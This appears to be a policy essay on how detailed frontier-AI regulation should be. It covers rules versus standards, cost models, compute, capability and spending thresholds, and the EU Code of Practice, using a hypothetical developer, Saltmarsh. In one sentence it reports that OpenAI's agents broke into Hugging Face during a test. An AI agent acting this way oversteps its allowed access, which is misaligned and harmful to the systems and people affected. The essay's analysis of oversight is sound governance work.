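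Diver expects the right amount of detail to depend on the kind of decision. Offences that are easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, need plain rules, and so do agencies with thousands of cases. Licensing decisions are usually rarer and larger, and require officials to predict how somebody will behave, so it matters more that the rule fits the case. Driving licences are an exception because there are so many.

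An undeclared training run resembles the hidden chemicals. Deciding which safeguards a frontier model needs is more like a licensing decision, even where the developer doesn't need permission, because it is rare, involves a lot of money and depends on a forecast. Diver's reasoning therefore supports a plain duty to declare large training runs, followed by a tailored assessment of each model.

### More than ten uses

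*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this once, in advance, for a rule, while developers, lawyers and courts do it in each case for a standard.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per use. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 10n. The total costs are equal at ten uses, and the rule is cheaper after that.

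Frontier AI has few uses by the standards of most law. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. The law also goes out of date quickly, and someone then has to pay the 100 again. If officials apply the law once to each model, the costs over three years are these:

| | 5 models a year | 15 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 460 |
| Rule that lasts all three years | 115 | 145 |
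| Rule that needs rewriting every year | 315 | 345 |
| Rule that needs rewriting every six months | 615 | 645 |

With 15 models a year, a detailed rule is worth writing if it lasts a year, but not if it lasts only six months. With five models a year, it has to last longer than that. Developers' shift to reasoning techniques made some advice on counting compute obsolete within about a year, so a detailed rule on that subject would have been borderline even with 15 models a year.

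Where the trigger is set also affects how precise the duties should be. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that about 30 new models would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and about 17 would pass California's threshold of 10^26. A given duty would therefore apply to more new models in the EU than in California, so the EU has more reason to define it precisely.

But even a few models can lead to many uses of the law, because a developer consults it when planning a training run, giving staff access to a new model or changing a safeguard. If each of the 15 models raises ten such questions, there are 450 uses over three years. The standard then costs 4,510, and a rule that needs rewriting every six months costs 1,050. Standards also become cheaper if each decision settles the question for later cases, which requires the regulator to publish its decisions.

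These calculations leave out the effect of rules on behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out beforehand what it requires, which is a further advantage of rules.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. A standard can be complicated in practice, since a court deciding whether Saltmarsh took reasonable care may look at twenty facts. In a 1995 article, he modelled how much detail is best. More detail separates harmful conduct from harmless conduct more accurately, but it also takes more work to understand, and some people won't bother to find out which category they are in. A frontier developer will pay its lawyers to find out. A start-up that adapts an open model might not, so detail makes more sense in a law for OpenAI than in one for thousands of small companies.

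### How good the regulator's judgement has to be

A tailored rule also has to put models in the right category. Suppose 20 models a year exceed a compute threshold and five of them are dangerous. Outside testing costs $5 million per model and prevents $50 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous and none if it isn't. A simple rule that requires testing for all 20 models costs $100 million.

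Under a tailored rule, officials spend $500,000 screening each model and send for testing only the ones they consider dangerous. If they are always right, the total cost is $35 million. Each dangerous model they miss adds $45 million, which is the harm minus the cost of the test they skipped. If they miss one of the five, the total is $80 million and the tailored rule is still better, but it is no longer better if they miss two, which brings the total to $125 million.

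If each dangerous model caused $500 million of harm instead, a single miss would raise the total to $530 million. Officials' judgment would have to be almost perfect to justify excusing any model from testing.

The result is different below the threshold, where the simple rule requires nothing. Suppose officials screen another 20 models for $10 million in total and find one like Kestrel. They save $35 million if the harm is $50 million, and $485 million if it is $500 million. They gain even if they overlook other dangerous models, as long as they don't raise too many false alarms, which cost $5 million each. So an inexperienced regulator should use its judgement to add duties before using it to remove them. The inflation-cap model supported the same order because a regulator might want to be lenient, but in this example the reason is only that it can make mistakes.

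To screen a model properly, officials need a version without its safeguards, enough computing power to run it, the results of both failed and successful tests, and someone who can tell whether a score on a hacking test matters. The best time to screen is usually between training and release. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that software, unlike a human decision-maker, is complete before anyone relies on it, so a regulator can examine the decisions it would make. Results after release depend partly on luck, since a lender whose borrowers default in a recession may have had a sensible algorithm.

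The paper shows with an example that inspecting an algorithm can be worthwhile even when it costs more than checking results. Its main case is lending, where the algorithm does one job and repayments eventually show how well it did. A frontier model does many jobs, so officials have no short list to check. It may also do harm before they can check it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

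Bank supervision gives an idea of how many staff this takes. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 in total. That is about as many as the EU's AI Office employed for all its work earlier in 2026. Large banks are sprawling businesses and may need more supervisors than an AI developer does. But bank supervisors have agreed measures of risk to work with.

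### Writing the detail later

An inexperienced regulator can start with broad principles and add detail later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes first requiring developers to follow principles such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how each company applied them, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. As knowledge improved, regulators would turn more of the principles into specific rules, such as which dangerous abilities to test for and how. They would still write some rules immediately, and they would choose the level of detail separately for each requirement.

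A principle is worded like a standard, but a supervisor interprets it in regular dealings with the company, whereas a court would interpret a standard after an accident. Saltmarsh would hear what officials thought of its testing before it released Kestrel. That removes some of the uncertainty that can make companies test too much or give up on testing.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list openly:

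- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The fourth and fifth assumptions are both true at the start, so principles leave a company the most freedom when the supervisor is least able to notice that the company is abusing it. The sixth assumption resolves this for crude failures, since an official who couldn't design a biology test can still see that Saltmarsh didn't run one. But a new agency is unlikely to be able to judge the hard cases, given that even METR, whose staff test models professionally, couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some rules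 should therefore come first, particularly ones that officials can enforce without much expertise, such as duties to declare training runs, keep logs and give inspectors access.

Bullock (2026) would impose even less for now. He and Christoph Winter, a colleague at the Institute for Law & AI, call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term but prepare to regulate well if much more powerful systems arrive. They would protect whistleblowers, make it easier for agencies to hire technical staff, require developers to report information and encourage them to secure their laboratories. Bullock thinks these steps improve security without significantly harming innovation. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of what is possible, saying it gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

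Bullock would put off spending the 100 in Kaplow's example. If there is an even chance that a rule will turn out to be useless, waiting to find out saves 50 on average, so it is worth waiting if going without the rule in the meantime does less than 50 of harm.

This assumes the option will still be available later. Callander's argument about growing industries suggests it may not be, because companies could become too powerful to regulate by the time a government has hired the right experts. A reader commenting on Bullock's article raised the related difficulty of deciding when to use the new powers. Another reader argued that it is now harder to build an expert staff at the US Federal Trade Commission because, by the reader's account, a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 ended the agency's political independence. Bullock concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

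A legislature could reduce the first two problems by writing the trigger into law now. For instance, it could enact stricter duties that start automatically once any model passes a specified hacking test. The government would still be free to prepare, but it would need a new law to back out.

### What to attach the detail to

Detailed duties need a trigger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) follow Heim and Koessler's proposal in using compute thresholds to identify models worth a closer look and capability thresholds to determine which of them need more safeguards. They add a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

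Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once per billion flight hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year of operation.

An invented example shows how such a limit could help to set a capability threshold. Let N be the number of groups that attempt a major cyberattack each year, p₀ each group's chance of success without the model, p₁ its chance with the model, and s the share of groups that the developer's safeguards stop from using it. For small chances, the model raises the yearly risk of a successful attack by about

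N · (p₁ − p₀) · (1 − s).

If a model doubles each of 100 groups' chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, the risk without safeguards rises by one percentage point. If the limit is half a point, the safeguards must stop at least half of the groups. A regulator could turn this into a capability threshold: any model that doubles attackers' success in a specified trial would need safeguards that stop at least half of them. The regulator would not have to re-estimate the overall risk for each model.

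But nobody knows N. If there are ten such groups, the model needs no safeguards under this limit, but if there are 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 95 per cent of them. Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are very unreliable and that companies may be tempted to produce low ones, so they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They still see a benefit in stating a limit, partly because a company then finds it harder to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

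A more serious weakness is that the compute threshold comes first, so models below it never reach the later stages. Kestrel, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below an American-style compute threshold, and no one would compare its hacking ability with the capability threshold. Reasoning techniques have made the compute filter less reliable, so the arrangement now needs a second way to select models for the later stages.

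In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing the duties on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Some argue that certain dangers don't come from any single model. A company may let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It may also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. A capability trigger gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because they come under the law only if they find one.

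Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. A covered company could instead report any major new abilities it had found at regular intervals, and file extra reports whenever it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. They compare this with banking, where a company's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does. The banking analogy is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but weaker for an open model, which the developer no longer controls.

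Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be easy to notice in such a small industry. Defining covered research could cause more trouble, because a company such as Google would have to separate its spending on that research from the rest of its research budget.

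The obvious gap in a threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending is a small company with a dangerous model. Saltmarsh has revenues of $300 million and might never spend that much. Ball had made much the same objection to relative thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. If the cost of training a given ability falls 3.9-fold a year, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $66 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if highly dangerous abilities spread this way, but they argue that the law would still need to cover the largest developers because they would still pose distinctive risks.

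They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, but their budgets change at least as fast as the models do. A company whose spending quadruples each year, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently has, goes from $100 million to over $1 billion in less than two years.

The heavier duties in the American state laws don't apply to Saltmarsh either, because it falls below their thresholds for both compute and revenue. A law that covered every company with high spending, and any smaller company whose model met a specified test for danger, would keep most of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want and close the gap.

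### The EU Code of Practice

The EU already combines these approaches. Independent experts drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Whether a model falls under that chapter depends mostly on a numerical threshold, but much of what the chapter then requires depends on the provider's own assessment.

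The provider first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and manage risk. It then works through the following steps for each model:

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the provider has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Whether the model poses other systemic risks |
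| Analyse them | Test the model, work out how harm could come about and estimate the risk | Which tests to trust and what the results mean |
| Decide whether they are acceptable | Define measurable risk tiers, based at least on capabilities, and leave a safety margin | Where each tier begins and how wide the margin should be |
| Reduce them | Add safeguards against harm and security against theft, and don't go ahead while the risk is unacceptable | Which measures are enough |
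| Report | Send the AI Office a report on the model, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to justify the decision to release |

The third step matters most. Saltmarsh itself decides where the serious tier starts in its framework. Kestrel needs strong safeguards if the tier starts at the level of one professional hacker, but may need very little if it starts at the level of an expert team. As Koessler and colleagues note, the Act says that measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for how much risk is too much.

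Choosing testers also requires judgement. The Code generally expects outside evaluators, but a provider may do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Someone has to decide whether the two models are similar enough, and how hard the provider looked.

Saltmarsh has less freedom here than it would under the American state laws. It can't leave out biology, even though Kestrel is mediocre at it. The AI Office will read the report and can use its formal powers if it isn't satisfied. The public sees less than the AI Office, because providers only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

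In Kaplow's terms, the Code lowers the cost of each use. Reports that follow the same steps are easier to compare, and officials who have examined one provider's tiers for hacking can use them to question another's. A provider outside the Code has to show compliance some other way, so the AI Office has to assess more individually. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

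The incident deadlines will work even if the AI Office is short of experts, because checking them only requires counting days, but the risk tiers won't. If officials never tell a provider that it has set a tier too high, companies have about as much freedom under the Code as they would if they wrote their own rules. The AI Office has not yet publicly rejected a provider's tier, but its formal powers are only a few months old.

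### Who can afford complexity

Large companies cope best with complicated rules because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a tailored regime requires lawyers, testers and security staff who cost $15 million a year. That is 5 per cent of Saltmarsh's revenue but less than 0.1 per cent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The larger company may even welcome the regime if it keeps competitors out.

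Large companies are also better able to shape the rules. If regulators start with principles and later turn the industry's best practices into rules, the companies with the biggest safety teams will in effect write the first drafts. Anthropic already had a safety framework when three American states began to require one. The requirement may be good policy, but complying cost Anthropic less than it cost a competitor that had to start from nothing.

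Close supervision makes this influence harder to see. Supervisors depend on the company for information and deal with the same people for years, and some will hope to work there later at a much higher salary. They may come to share the company's view of its problems without doing anything improper. A supervisor who can adjust duties in private can grant a company far more than one who only checks a FLOP count. Agencies can move staff between companies, restrict which jobs they take next and publish the reasons for each concession. However, when staff move, a new team has to learn the company's systems.

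Tailoring sometimes saves small companies money. If the simple rule requires $5 million of outside testing for every covered model, Saltmarsh has to pay for biology tests that will find nothing. A tailored rule might require only a $2 million hacking test. Saltmarsh then comes out ahead if proving that Kestrel is mediocre at biology costs less than the $3 million it saves on testing.

Whether a tailored rule is worth its cost depends a lot on who pays for the first screening. If the regulator does it with its own staff and tests, a small company gets a rule that fits its model without needing a large compliance department. The regulator could recover the money from the biggest developers, and New York already makes large developers share its regulator's costs. The regulator would have to set the fees by a fixed formula, or the companies that pay them could bargain over its budget.
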